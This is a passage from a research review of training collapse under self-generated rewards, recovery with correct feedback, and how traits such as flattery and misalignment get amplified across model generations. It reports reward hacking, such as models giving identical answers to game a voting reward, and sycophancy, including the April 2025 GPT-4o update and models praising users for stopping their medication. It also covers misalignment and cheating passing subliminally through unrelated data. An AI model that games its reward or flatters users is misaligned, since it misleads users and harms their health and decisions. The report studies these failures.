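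Some of this fall occurs because the researchers selected problems that ended with a wrong answer. The high starting figure is more informative because it shows that the correct answer was often ahead at first.

The researchers call this early period the "extinction window". They track it with the flip rate, how often the winning answer changes from one step to the next. The flip rate rises while answers compete and falls once the votes settle. In these runs, the correct answer made up 41.1 per cent of samples while the flip rate was high and 3.3 per cent after it fell. A trainer can measure the flip rate without knowing any correct answers, but a low rate may mean the model has settled on either the right answer or a wrong one.

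The amount of damage is less clear. Lin and colleagues report that accuracy fell on 53.8 per cent of the MATH-500 problems under this training, by an average of 63 percentage points, and that only 0.2 per cent of the problems were newly learned. These figures imply an overall loss of about 34 points, yet the model's pass@1 on MATH-500 rose from 43.9 to 52.1 per cent. Lin and colleagues attribute the rise to greater reliability on problems the model could already solve, but their own breakdown shows a slight decline on those problems.

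Their method, TTRL-Guard, makes three changes:

- It reduces the reward on problems where the winning answer keeps changing.
- While the flip rate is high, it gives a small reward to losing answers with at least a quarter of the votes.
- It skips some updates on problems that once had competing answers and have since settled on one.

The table shows average pass@1 on four mathematics benchmarks.

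| Model | Before training | Majority vote | TTRL-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.3% | 24.1% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.3% | 42.3% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.3% | 57.6% | 59.7% |

On the Llama model, TTRL-Guard also reduced the share of problems that got worse from 60.2 per cent (given as 53.8 elsewhere in the paper) to 28.0 per cent. A rival method, SCOPE, which also uses the model's confidence in its reasoning steps, did slightly better on that model, with an average of 29.6 per cent. TTRL-Guard gives a minority answer more time to win the vote, whether the answer is right or wrong. It does not protect a correct answer that has fewer than 16 of the 64 votes.

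### When one answer spreads to every question

A model that settles on a different answer to each question can still be useful if most of those answers are right. It fails more badly if it learns to give the same answer to almost every question. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used majority voting to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems. For two of the sets, the model's best scores on separate tests roughly matched those from training with correct answers.

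On the third dataset, DAPO-17k, which has 17,398 harder problems, test accuracy rose for about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. At its peak, the model reached about 75 per cent of the final performance achieved with true rewards. As accuracy fell, the voting reward jumped. The model ended up writing random-looking text followed by nearly the same final answer to every question. This earns the maximum reward because identical answers always agree.

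Rahman and colleagues saw a similar failure when they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a general-purpose model, on science questions. Majority voting helped at first, but after about 500 steps the model converged on a single output. In their comparison, only models with extra mathematical pretraining made lasting gains.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* describes collapse as a fundamental limit of rewards that come from the model itself. Even with the most stable settings in the paper, majority-vote training on DAPO-17k collapsed after about 1,000 steps, roughly four passes through the data.

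The paper also has a theorem about a single question, with the KL penalty's reference reset to the latest model each round. If every round reaches its optimum with β = 1, a wrong answer's probability rises from 50 per cent to 73, 88 and then 95 per cent over three rounds. Resetting the reference protected rare correct answers when the reward came from outside the model, but here it helps the wrong answer become dominant.

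The theorem assumes that the winning answer never changes. It therefore describes what happens once the winning answer is fixed, but doesn't prove that a wrong answer will keep winning.

The paper's experiments also show that collapse across questions isn't inevitable. It reports training the same model for 600 steps on sets of between 32 and 16,384 problems. Performance stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more the model began to exploit the voting reward. Shafayat and colleagues likewise saw no collapse when they trained on the 30 problems of a single mathematics competition. They suggest that with so few problems, the model's samples soon agree on each one. Once all the samples agree, the reward differences are zero and training stops.

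### Using collapse to compare models

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* proposes using how quickly a model collapses to estimate how much it would gain from ordinary training with true rewards. Its "Model Collapse Step" is the first step at which the accuracy of the voting reward falls below 1 per cent. With settings that speed up collapse, three of the seven models tested collapsed within 22 steps, and the other four took 112 to 195. Models that lasted longer tended to gain more from true rewards.

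The test used less than a fifth as many tokens as training all seven models with true rewards. But the correlation comes from only seven models, and the large gap between the two groups could account for much of it. Someone also has to know the answers to at least some of the questions, because the paper defines reward accuracy by comparing the voting reward with the true one, even though it says the measure needs no correct answers.

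### Why wrong votes can still help

The case for majority voting depends on the fact that one training step usually combines many questions. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* used 256 questions per step, with 16 responses to each, and compared the update from the votes with the one that true rewards would have given for the same responses. The two updates are identical on questions where the majority is right, so any difference comes from questions where it is wrong.

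These differences can largely cancel out in a large batch. If the errors on different questions push the model in unrelated directions, their total grows like the square root of the number of questions. The useful parts of the updates share a direction, so their total grows in proportion to the number of questions. Four times as many questions give about four times as much useful change but only twice as much error.

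The type of error therefore matters more than the number of errors. The table shows results for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The last column estimates the cosine between the average update under each reward and the average update under true rewards. A value of 1 means the same direction and a negative value means a partly opposite one. (Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.)

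| Reward | Responses misjudged | Cosine with true-reward update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| True reward with random mistakes | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| True reward with mistakes based on length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| True reward with more mistakes based on length | 31.4% | −0.129 |

In the length-based mistakes, the longest correct responses were marked wrong and the shortest incorrect ones were marked right. These mistakes pushed the model in the same direction on every question, so a larger batch couldn't cancel them out. Self-certainty had this problem to a lesser degree, with a cosine of about 0.90.

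In the first training batch of a larger model, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions. The researchers estimate that the combined update made correct answers more likely on 82 per cent of these, because the other questions in the batch had much more influence than the question's own wrong vote. The model's answers also improved on problems outside the training set. Of 66 difficult problems where the majority answer was wrong at the start, 13 had a correct majority after 20 training steps, while 4.4 per cent of the initially correct majorities became wrong.

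True rewards still did better than voting. On all of MATH-500, voting raised the accuracy of the most common answer among 64 samples from 74.7 to 77.2 per cent, while true rewards raised it to 84.5 per cent.

These results don't contradict the lock-in experiments, because no vote was reinforcing the wrong answers to these 66 problems. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* shows both effects in one run, in which a model was trained on 32 problems chosen because the most common answer was wrong. After 100 steps, the most common answer was still wrong on all 32, but accuracy on two other sets of problems had improved.

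However, the comparison of updates includes only questions with at least one right and one wrong response, which were 164 of the 256 in the larger model's first batch. It therefore leaves out the questions on which voting has the least chance of finding the correct answer, those where every response is wrong. On these questions, a true reward gives no update, but a vote still strengthens the most common wrong answer.

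The training runs were also short. Twenty steps of 256 questions each cover 5,120 questions, while the run by Shafayat and colleagues on DAPO-17k peaked after roughly 6,400 to 9,600. The comparison is rough because the models and settings differ, but the shorter runs may have ended before a collapse could begin. Over the nine steps the researchers checked, the voting errors were already accumulating slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

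Rahman and colleagues tested how much wrong labelling a model can tolerate over a longer run by replacing some of the correct answers in the training data with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models kept improving on mathematics and science with up to 70 per cent of the answers replaced. Llama models got worse results once half the answers were wrong, though on mathematics their training reward still rose almost as fast as with correct answers. Errors can cancel well enough for a model to learn from many wrong labels, but this depends on the model and the subject.

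### Which remedies use outside information

Some remedies change the vote without adding evidence about which answer is right. Hwang and colleagues list methods that replace the reward when agreement is uncertain or filter out ambiguous samples. A trainer could also penalise answers with little support and reward no answer. In the eight-sample example, a penalty of 1 on each answer with a single vote would raise the correct answer from 25 to 26 per cent. The ordinary vote lowered it to 21.5 per cent. But the leading wrong answer would still rise from 37.5 to 41 per cent, and if the correct answer had only one vote, it would be penalised too.

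Shafayat and colleagues tested three other remedies. The first is to stop training when accuracy peaks on a small set of problems with known answers. One per cent of DAPO-17k, about 174 problems, was enough to find a good stopping point. The second is to take the votes from a fixed copy of the original model. The model being trained could then no longer change its own labels, which made training more stable with similar performance, but labels that were wrong at the start stayed wrong. The third is to train only on the easiest third of the problems. This delayed collapse even when the researchers chose the problems by how strongly the model's answers agreed with each other.

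| Remedy | Outside information |
|---|---|
| Stopping at the peak on labelled problems | Correct answers, used only to decide when to stop |
| Votes from a fixed copy of the model | None |
| Training on problems with strong agreement | None |
| TTRL-Guard | None |
| Penalties for low agreement | None |
| Tools that check answers before the vote | The results of the tools' checks |
| Training on verified solutions before voting starts | Reasoning that leads to known correct answers |

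The last remedy, from Rahman and colleagues, is to give the model outside information before voting begins, so that its votes are more useful. They first trained a small Llama model on written reasoning for 43,500 mathematics problems, keeping only examples with correct final answers. Majority voting then improved its test performance, and the gains were larger if the model had also trained on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Voting didn't produce these gains when they used the same problems without the reasoning.

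A model can also grade itself by checking each answer instead of counting votes. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Checking a solution takes only simple arithmetic, though finding one can be hard. The reward came from the model's judgements of its own solutions.

At about step 200, the reward became less accurate as the model found solutions that its own check wrongly accepted. The reward's accuracy then recovered, and the model kept improving at the puzzle. An instruction-tuned version improved from just over 60 per cent to more than 80. The version without instruction tuning succeeded with only one of the two checking prompts the researchers tried.

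The paper classes this as an external reward, although the same model does the checking. Each puzzle states its target, so the model can test a popular answer and find that it is wrong, even though no new information enters during training.

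## Whether correct feedback restores a model that has already collapsed

Most of the remedies so far act before a model collapses or while it is collapsing. A more direct way to test whether collapse is permanent is to let it happen and then give the model correct feedback. Few researchers have tried this, and their experiments are small.

### Switching from confidence to real tests

The switch from confidence rewards to real tests described at the start of this report was part of a larger experiment. Jin and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 6,753 programming problems with four confidence rewards, then trained checkpoints saved at several points for 40 steps using GRPO with real tests.

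The confidence rewards had mostly taught the model to write less. Under the self-certainty reward, the average response shrank from about 7,300 tokens to under 1,000 by step 90, and the model's use of words associated with reasoning fell by more than half. The table shows accuracy on LiveCodeBench v5, a set of 279 programming problems, after training returned to real tests. A model trained on real tests from the start reached 15.4 per cent.

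| Confidence reward used first | Switch at step 50 | Switch at step 80 | Switch at step 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.1% | 12.5% | 12.0% |
| Gap between the two likeliest tokens | 14.6% | – | 14.2% |
| Low entropy at each token | 15.1% | – | 14.8% |
| Average log-probability | 14.3% | – | 13.9%, then 12.9% |

In their main text, Jin and colleagues write that late switches left all four models with a loss that GRPO "cannot recover". The self-certainty model's results fit this claim, but they report in the appendix that two of the other three models came within half a point of those that had switched early. Only the average log-probability model, which had collapsed furthest, got worse again before the end of training.

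Their explanation is that a collapsed model's answers are too alike for GRPO to learn from. This can't fully explain the results, because the self-certainty model did not recover even though its entropy at step 105 was 0.14, slightly above the 0.13 of the two models that did.

Those two may have had less to recover. In runs that kept the confidence reward, the three models besides the self-certainty one still scored between 13.3 and 13.9 per cent after 150 to 170 steps. The self-certainty model had fallen to 9.3 per cent by step 200.

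### What 40 steps can show

Forty steps of 64 problems each cover 2,560 problems, or 38 per cent of the training set. The 15.4 per cent figure matches the score Jin and colleagues report for GRPO after 100 steps, so the restored models probably received less than half as much correct feedback as the model they were compared with. The low-entropy model was still improving when its run ended.

The results therefore show that two heavily collapsed models could quickly regain most of their accuracy, but they don't establish that the self-certainty model had lost anything permanently. A 40-step test would have missed the late recovery in Che and colleagues' refusal experiments.

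Some of the differences are also too small to interpret. Jin and colleagues scored four programs per problem, or 1,116 in total. The late drop in the average log-probability model, from 13.9 to 12.9 per cent, is about 11 programs and could easily be chance. The gap between 15.4 and 12.0 per cent is about 38 programs, which is harder to dismiss as chance.

Slow recovery may be reason enough for a developer to abandon a collapsed model. The original model reached 15.4 per cent with ordinary training, so repairing the self-certainty model would make sense only if it took less correct feedback than starting again.

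### Correct rewards after too much imitation

A model can also lose variety by imitating the same worked examples for too long. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, found that performance on reasoning problems unlike the training examples often peaked early in the imitation stage and then fell, even as performance on familiar problems improved. Reinforcement learning afterwards restored the lost ability, but only when it started from a limited range of saved models, and performance usually didn't exceed the early peak.

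Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, studied the effects of too much imitation training. They trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 5,000 worked solutions for 1 to 5.8 passes through the data. They then gave each version 400 steps of reinforcement learning with real tests, using groups of eight attempts.

More imitation raised the model's pass@1 from 15.1 to 18.7 per cent, which made it look like a better starting point, but its best pass@10 during the later training fell from 80.6 to 48.1 per cent. In the run that Aphale and Liu describe in detail, the rewards were correct throughout. The most heavily trained version's pass@10 still fell from 52.7 per cent at step 50 to 17.6 per cent at step 200, then recovered to 33.1 per cent by step 400.

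They attribute the failure to groups that carry no signal. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all eight attempts get the same result with probability

(1 − p)⁸ + p⁸.

This exceeds 50 per cent when p is below 8.3 per cent, and is 85 per cent at the model's low point of p = 2 per cent.

The formula explains why learning would slow down, but not why the model got worse, since a group with no signal doesn't change the policy. Aphale and Liu suggest that weight decay, which shrinks the weights, and leftover momentum in the optimiser caused the decline. The formula also implies that 15 per cent of groups still provide a signal. Aphale and Liu write in their appendix that they saw no recovery after the collapse, but pass@10 nearly doubled over the last 200 steps.

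Two attempts to rescue the overtrained model failed:

- Adding a KL penalty lowered the best pass@10 from 52.7 to 46.1 per cent. If the reference was the overtrained model itself, as is usual, the penalty pulled towards the state that needed repair. Aphale and Liu tried only one penalty weight.
- Label smoothing, which trains the model to leave a little probability on every token, raised pass@1 to 60 per cent before reinforcement learning began. The best pass@10 afterwards was only 21.4 per cent. Since pass@10 can't be lower than pass@1, the model must have lost most of its ability by the first check at step 50.

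A larger DeepSeek coding model did not have this problem. Its pass@1 started at 35 to 41 per cent, far above the 8.3 per cent threshold, and its pass@10 improved slightly after every amount of imitation tested. Long imitation alone therefore doesn't make a model untrainable. The danger seems greatest when the model also succeeds too rarely for the rewards to guide it.

### Feeding real data to a collapsed generator

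Only two of the experiments here return real data to a generative model after it has collapsed. Both found substantial recovery.

In *Nepotistically Trained Generative Image Models Collapse*, Bohacek and Farid (2023) retrained Stable Diffusion, an open image model, on 900 faces in each round. When the model had generated a quarter of those faces itself, its output was badly distorted after five rounds. Training on only real faces did not cause this distortion. They then retrained the distorted model for five more rounds on only real faces.

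The model's FID returned to its original level, but some faces still had artefacts. Bohacek and Farid write that the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its description, almost recovered, but their reported averages are 27.3 for the repaired model and 35.1 for the original, a sizeable gap. They conclude that the model can heal only partially. The experiment used only 900 faces per round, so more varied data might allow a fuller recovery.

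In *Silent Collapse*, Zhang (2026) trained a small language model on TinyStories and then on its own stories for several generations. Zhang then tried to repair the models from generations 2, 4, 6 and 8 with different amounts of treatment. The table gives perplexity after treatment, where lower is better.

| Generation | 0.5% real text, 400 steps | 2% real text, 800 steps | 10% real text, 1,600 steps |
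|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63.9 | 51.3 | 41.4 |
| 4 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 36.9 |
| 6 | 92.0 | 53.5 | 37.6 |
| 8 | 123.9 | 61.3 | 38.8 |

The later models stayed much worse than the earlier ones after the weakest treatment, but the difference disappeared after the strongest, which used 80 times as much real text. In this single series of models, deeper collapse increased the amount of real text needed for repair but didn't make repair impossible.

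None of the repaired models came close to the perplexity of 11 to 12 in runs that Zhang had kept from collapsing. The treatment itself may be responsible for what looks like lasting damage, because even its strongest version used 90 per cent synthetic text, whereas the text in the runs that didn't collapse was only about a quarter synthetic on average. The generation 2 model, saved before collapse usually became visible, also ended up slightly worse than the other three.

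Zhang's test on GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, supports the same conclusion. With a steady 10 per cent of real text, perplexity rose to 34.0 by the third generation and then fell to 29.7 by the tenth. Entropy dropped by half, then partly recovered. Without the steady supply of real text, perplexity reached 208.

These results are hard to reconcile with Xie and Hu's statement that recovery is "nearly impossible". But neither FID nor perplexity shows whether the models are producing unusual faces or rare words again.

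### A collapse that sometimes reverses itself

Sometimes the correct signal is always present but stops reaching the part of the model that depends on it. Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, found this in a looped language model, which passes each token through the same layers up to four times. A learned gate determines when to stop.

Training weights each pass's prediction error by the gate's probability of stopping after that pass. If the gate learns early to stop after the first pass, the later passes get almost no training, so the gate is unlikely to start using them. To counter this, the trainers add a regulariser, a penalty with weight β that pulls the gate towards using all four exits equally.

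The table shows what happened in runs that began at the full learning rate instead of building up to it.

| β | Highest chance of stopping after pass one | Later chance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | 100% | Still collapsed when the run stopped at step 2,267 |
| 0.10 | 100% | 11% | Recovered by about step 1,000 |
| 0.15 | 99% | 14% | Recovered by about step 1,000 |
| 0.50 | 66% | 20% | Never collapsed |

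Such small changes in β matter because the exit probabilities depend on it exponentially. For fixed prediction errors, the best compromise between error and penalty gives each exit a probability proportional to e^(−error/β). If each later pass has an error 0.9 higher than the first, then at β = 0.15 each later exit is about 0.25 per cent as likely as the first. At β = 0.05 that ratio is cubed, to about 15 in a billion, so the later passes get practically no training.

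The run at 0.05 was too short to show that the collapse was permanent. When Marchenko and colleagues used the same β but raised the learning rate gradually, the gate stayed near 90 per cent for about 500 steps and recovered by about step 1,500.

The regulariser only keeps the later passes in use, as the floor on an automaton's action probabilities does for its actions, so that the errors on the training text can show whether those passes help. It doesn't encode how many passes are best.

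### Going back to a saved copy

A developer can also abandon the collapsed model and return to a copy saved earlier. This restores the lost behaviours without teaching them again, so it says nothing about whether the collapsed model could have recovered. (Resetting the KL penalty's reference is different, since it leaves the model itself unchanged.)

*Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a rollback while training a 9-billion-parameter agent to research questions on the web. When entropy falls sharply and the outcome reward has stopped improving, the rule restores the model and optimiser from before the fall, strengthens an entropy bonus and lowers the learning rate by a quarter.

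In the reported run, training resumed from step 20 and continued to step 25. Entropy eventually recovered, and the agent scored higher on validation questions than it had on the original path. Tai and colleagues conclude that the extra exploration uncovered strategies the collapsed agent could no longer reach. They don't report giving the collapsed agent the same entropy bonus and learning rate, so that conclusion is untested. The run also changed both settings together, so their separate effects are unknown.

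Rollback works only if someone notices the collapse while a healthy copy still exists, and the collapse may not show up in the usual measures. In the looped model, the collapsed run had a prediction error of 2.38 at step 2,000, while the two runs that had recovered had errors of 2.36 and 2.39. Zhang found that internal measures such as entropy shrank before perplexity rose sharply in all five of his runs, typically two generations earlier.

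Aphale and Liu suggest stopping a reinforcement learning run at step 150 if entropy has fallen by more than half since step 10. That would save 62.5 per cent of the computation in a failed 400-step run. They chose the cutoff using one model, so it may not suit others.

### Why the feedback has to fit the mistake

Correct feedback can fail because it is too weak or because it doesn't address the mistake. In *Closed-Loop Knowledge Dynamics*, Wu, Yu and Yin (2026) tested both possibilities on systems that had stopped improving.

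One was a small game in which an agent had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal, where it earned its only reward. After 50,000 steps, none of the five trained agents succeeded. Another 100,000 steps with the same reward changed nothing because, although the reward was correct, the agents never reached the goal to earn it.

Wu and colleagues then had the agents imitate the moves of a program that had access to the location of everything. A thousand example moves had no effect. Ten thousand raised the success rate to 16 per cent, and 20,000 raised it to 70 per cent. After another 100,000 steps with the original reward, the agents given 20,000 examples succeeded 66 per cent of the time. These agents were learning a new skill, not recovering a lost one, but a collapsed model that never samples a right answer may also need examples before rewards can help.

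In another test, a language model revised its own program for ten rounds and got stuck on a wrong version. The model's parameters did not change. The table shows the share of hidden tests passed after different kinds of feedback on two real software bugs, averaged over five attempts.

| Feedback | File-size bug | File-pattern bug |
|---|---|---|
| None, more self-revision | 14.3% | 40.0% |
| General advice | 14.3% | 40.0% |
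| Feedback that didn't fit the bug | 13.7% | 40.0% |
| A report of the error | 46.9% | 52.0% |
| An explanation of the cause | Not tested | 100.0% |

General advice often led the model to rewrite much of the program without fixing anything. On the second bug, the error report sometimes produced a complete repair and sometimes made the program worse, while an explanation of the cause worked every time. These effects are probably overstated, because Wu and colleagues chose the two bugs partly based on whether targeted feedback made an informative difference.

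They also prove a minimum strength for useful feedback. Let P₀ be the distribution of the system's next output without feedback and P₁ the distribution with it. If feedback raises the chance of leaving the stuck state by η, then

KL(P₁ ‖ P₀) ≥ 2η².

Raising that chance by 50 percentage points, for example, requires a divergence of at least 0.5. But a large divergence doesn't guarantee improvement, because misleading feedback can also change the output greatly. Wu and colleagues didn't measure this divergence in their experiments.

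A system also needs less feedback when the feedback is relevant. In a third set of tests, a search program had settled near a poor solution to a numerical problem. Wu and colleagues let it search more widely and gave it a few extra data points. On a simple problem with two candidate regions, one well-chosen point raised the share of runs that found the best region from 10 to 93 per cent. With sixteen general points, 70 per cent of runs found it, and with sixteen misleading points, none did. On a harder, six-dimensional problem, 83 per cent of runs succeeded with sixteen well-chosen points and none succeeded with sixteen general ones.

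### What each remedy needs

| Remedy | What it needs from outside | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Replace confidence rewards with real tests | A test suite for each problem | Jin and colleagues: nearly full recovery in two of four late switches, within 40 steps |
| Reward correct answers after too much imitation | A test suite, and a model that still succeeds often enough | Aphale and Liu: partial recovery after a further collapse in one model; no collapse in another |
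| Retrain on real images | Real images | Bohacek and Farid: FID recovered, but some artefacts remained |
| Retrain on a mixture with real text | Real text, in larger amounts after a deeper collapse | Zhang: early and late models reached similar perplexity with the strongest treatment |
| Strengthen the pull towards neglected options | No new information, if training already includes a correct signal | Marchenko and colleagues: the gate recovered at two strengths, but not at a weaker one within 2,267 steps |
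| Return to a saved copy and explore more | A copy from before the collapse, and a reward that shows when progress has stopped | Tai and colleagues: better validation scores in one run; no test of the collapsed model |
| Show the learner what to do | An expert that can already do the task | Wu and colleagues: success rose from zero to 70 per cent with 20,000 example moves, but stayed at zero with 1,000 |
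| Explain the cause of an error | Someone or something that can diagnose it | Wu and colleagues: a complete repair in all five attempts on one bug |

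## Whether traits such as flattery and misalignment become entrenched

Flattery is harder to correct than a wrong answer to a mathematics problem because it can appear in almost any conversation, can't be checked against an answer key, and appeals to many users. But a trainer also has many chances to correct a trait that affects thousands of different answers.

### Seven traits over several generations

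Roe and colleagues ran the broadest test of whether traits grow when models learn from earlier models. Their seven traits were flattery, misalignment (in the form of risky financial advice), hopelessness, superstitious optimism, contempt for humanity, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, and a mystical tone that they call bliss. Each series of models began with a seed model trained on examples of one trait. GPT-4o-mini scored every model's answers to 12 questions for coherence and strength of the trait. A trait counted as amplified if, in the fourth generation or later, its score out of 100 was at least 15 points above the seed model's.

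In the imitation experiments, the models learned from either chat answers or free-form documents. Each generation usually started from the original model, so traits could pass between generations only through the text. Training on documents amplified the trait in 12 of 270 runs. With chat answers, the outcome depended on small details. Superstitious optimism grew when the seed model had learned from 24 examples, but almost vanished by the sixth generation when the seed model had learned from 26. Larger datasets made the traits more stable without making them stronger, and bliss stayed at roughly the same level for 20 generations.

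The researchers then repeated some of the amplified chat runs with new random seeds. The trait grew again in 43 of 170 repeats that kept the same seed model, but in only one of 170 that also retrained the seed model. The second figure probably understates how often amplification occurs, because retrained seed models often failed to acquire the trait. With the same seed model, the trait grew again in two thirds of repeats for hopelessness, one in eight for flattery and none for superstitious optimism.

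Amplifying a trait usually made the model unusable. The optimistic models wrote strings of lucky emojis, and the hopeless ones apologised endlessly. Roe and colleagues see this as a natural safeguard, since nobody would keep using such a model. But the models that became more flattering stayed fluent while they praised users for stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils. The safeguard was therefore weakest for flattery, which users may not complain about.

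### Why restarting from the original model matters

The third kind of training was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred response in a pair more likely relative to the other. The preferred responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original, to imitate users who always like the newest version best. When each generation continued from the previous one, bliss and superstitious optimism grew strongly, contempt for humanity grew moderately and misalignment barely grew. When each generation restarted from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared. In the one exception, the trait stopped growing after the second generation.

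Restarting each round from the original model makes a large difference because increases in a trait don't accumulate. Suppose 1 per cent of the original model's responses show the trait, and one round of training triples the odds that a response shows it. If each round continues from the latest model, the share rises to 3, 8, 21, 45 and then 71 per cent over five rounds. If each round restarts from the original model, the share is 3 per cent after every round.

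The reference policy in these experiments was the model at the start of each round, so nothing pulled the model back towards its original behaviour as training continued. As in majority-vote training, updating the reference lets the change build up.

Roe and colleagues also let a single model keep imitating its own documents without restarting, and found no significant amplification, so continuing from the latest model isn't enough to amplify a trait. Preferring new responses to old ones pushes a model in the same direction every round, whereas imitating its own samples doesn't, on average, push it in any particular direction.

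Coherence mostly stayed high under continued DPO, although sentences became much shorter. An entropy-based measure rose at first as the trait grew, so a developer watching for a fall in entropy would have missed the change.

The DPO experiments used a model with 4 billion parameters and mostly 40 to 160 pairs per round. The researchers also decided in advance that the newest response would always be preferred, but real users might turn against a trait once it became extreme. The results show a way traits can grow, but not how fast they would grow in a commercial model.

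### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A trait can also pass from one model to another through text unrelated to that trait. Cloud and co-authors described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls and have it write sequences of numbers. They remove anything that might refer to owls, then use the rest to train a "student" that starts as a copy of the same underlying model. The student becomes more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

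Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 filtered sequences from each teacher. One Qwen student mentioned Donald Trump in about 78 per cent of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06 per cent for a student trained on ordinary sequences. The researchers also trained a classifier to separate one teacher's sequences from ordinary ones, but it did barely better than chance, so filtering is unlikely to catch such a signal.

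However, the effect was weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, a European model. Some Qwen students even became less likely to name their teacher's preferred animal. The teacher and student also seem to need a common origin. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that when Qwen students were trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher, a model from a different family, none of the three animal preferences tested rose above its starting rate. The paper also found that a trait is more likely to transfer if researchers can produce it by adding a fixed vector to a model's internal activity.

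Models can also pass on more serious traits through number sequences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), students trained only on number sequences from a teacher inclined to cheat tried to hack a game in 58.3 per cent of episodes. Students may also acquire a trait that is only similar to the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested preferences for 30 colours and found strong transfer within groups of similar colours.

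A teacher model can pass on misalignment without writing the training text. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) had students answer harmless prompts themselves while a misaligned teacher supplied only the probability it gave to each token. The students became misaligned, more strongly than students that imitated the teacher's text. A developer who wants to keep out a teacher's traits therefore has to examine the teacher as well as the data.

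### When the loop passes through people

A model can learn opinions from its users and pass them on to other users, whose opinions then help train the next model. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop can entrench a false belief in a whole population.

In a mathematical model, an AI adviser and N − 1 people estimate an unknown number. At every step, each person takes a new measurement with random error but no bias. The AI combines everyone's current estimates and reports the result, which people combine with their own measurements. They mistakenly treat the report as independent evidence, although it already includes their own earlier estimates.

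Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each person's stated certainty, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's. One trip around the loop multiplies the influence of old evidence by

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

If this product is above one, the influence of old evidence grows exponentially, much faster than the evidence from new measurements. The group becomes ever more certain of a value that depends mainly on early measurements and is wrong with probability one. If the product is one or less, the group converges to the truth. With 100 people and one AI, the group locks in when both weights are 0.11, which gives a product of 1.21, but not when both are 0.09, which gives 0.81.

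New, unbiased data keeps arriving in this model, but above the threshold its share of the total evidence shrinks towards zero, so it can't correct the group. The theorem doesn't establish the size of the final error, which could be small because the group's belief is a weighted average of unbiased measurements. The greater danger is that people become too certain to notice that they are wrong.

Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which GPT-4.1-Nano played 100 people with opinions on a contested topic from a Reddit debating forum. In each round, these agents consulted an "authority", played by the same model, that had access to all their opinions. On all four topics tested, the opinions converged near one end of the scale. In the run on the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the agents began in two camps and closely agreed after 200 rounds. But the researchers had told the agents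 how much to trust the authority. The agents also received no new evidence, so the simulations didn't test whether evidence could reverse the convergence.

For evidence from real users, they analysed 837,989 conversations from WildChat, a year-long record of how people used a ChatGPT mirror site. They expected the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages to start falling faster, or rising more slowly, whenever the site switched to a newer version of GPT. On their main measure, this happened at all three switches.

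The evidence has several weaknesses:

- Over the whole period, the variety of these ideas fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5.
- Among the most active users, all six versions of the analysis found a negative effect, but only two were statistically significant. The main one was not (p = 0.07).
- Other changes around the three dates could have affected what people wrote.

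The authors call the evidence early-stage. Even a real fall in variety would not show that users held beliefs they could no longer revise.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The evidence that users' approval can strengthen a trait is clearer. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

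The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping flattery in check. The Decoder reports that ChatGPT's new memory feature made the problem worse and that OpenAI had no test specifically for flattery. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!* (2025), some testers found the model slightly "off", but OpenAI released it because users in trials had rated it well.

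The system did receive corrective feedback, since a thumbs-down is a penalty from outside the model. The feedback failed because it measured whether users liked a reply, and users can enjoy flattery. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's first statement, in which the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The problem became obvious only after the release, when users complained about the model's behaviour as a whole.

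OpenAI went back to an earlier version instead of retraining the new one, so the episode doesn't show that flattery is hard to train away. It also involved a single update, so it isn't evidence that flattery grows over many generations. Roe and colleagues nevertheless consider flattery likely to grow this way, because users may reward it every time a developer uses their ratings to update a model.

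### Reversing misalignment learned in fine-tuning

Most experiments on removing a harmful trait concern emergent misalignment, where training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects too.

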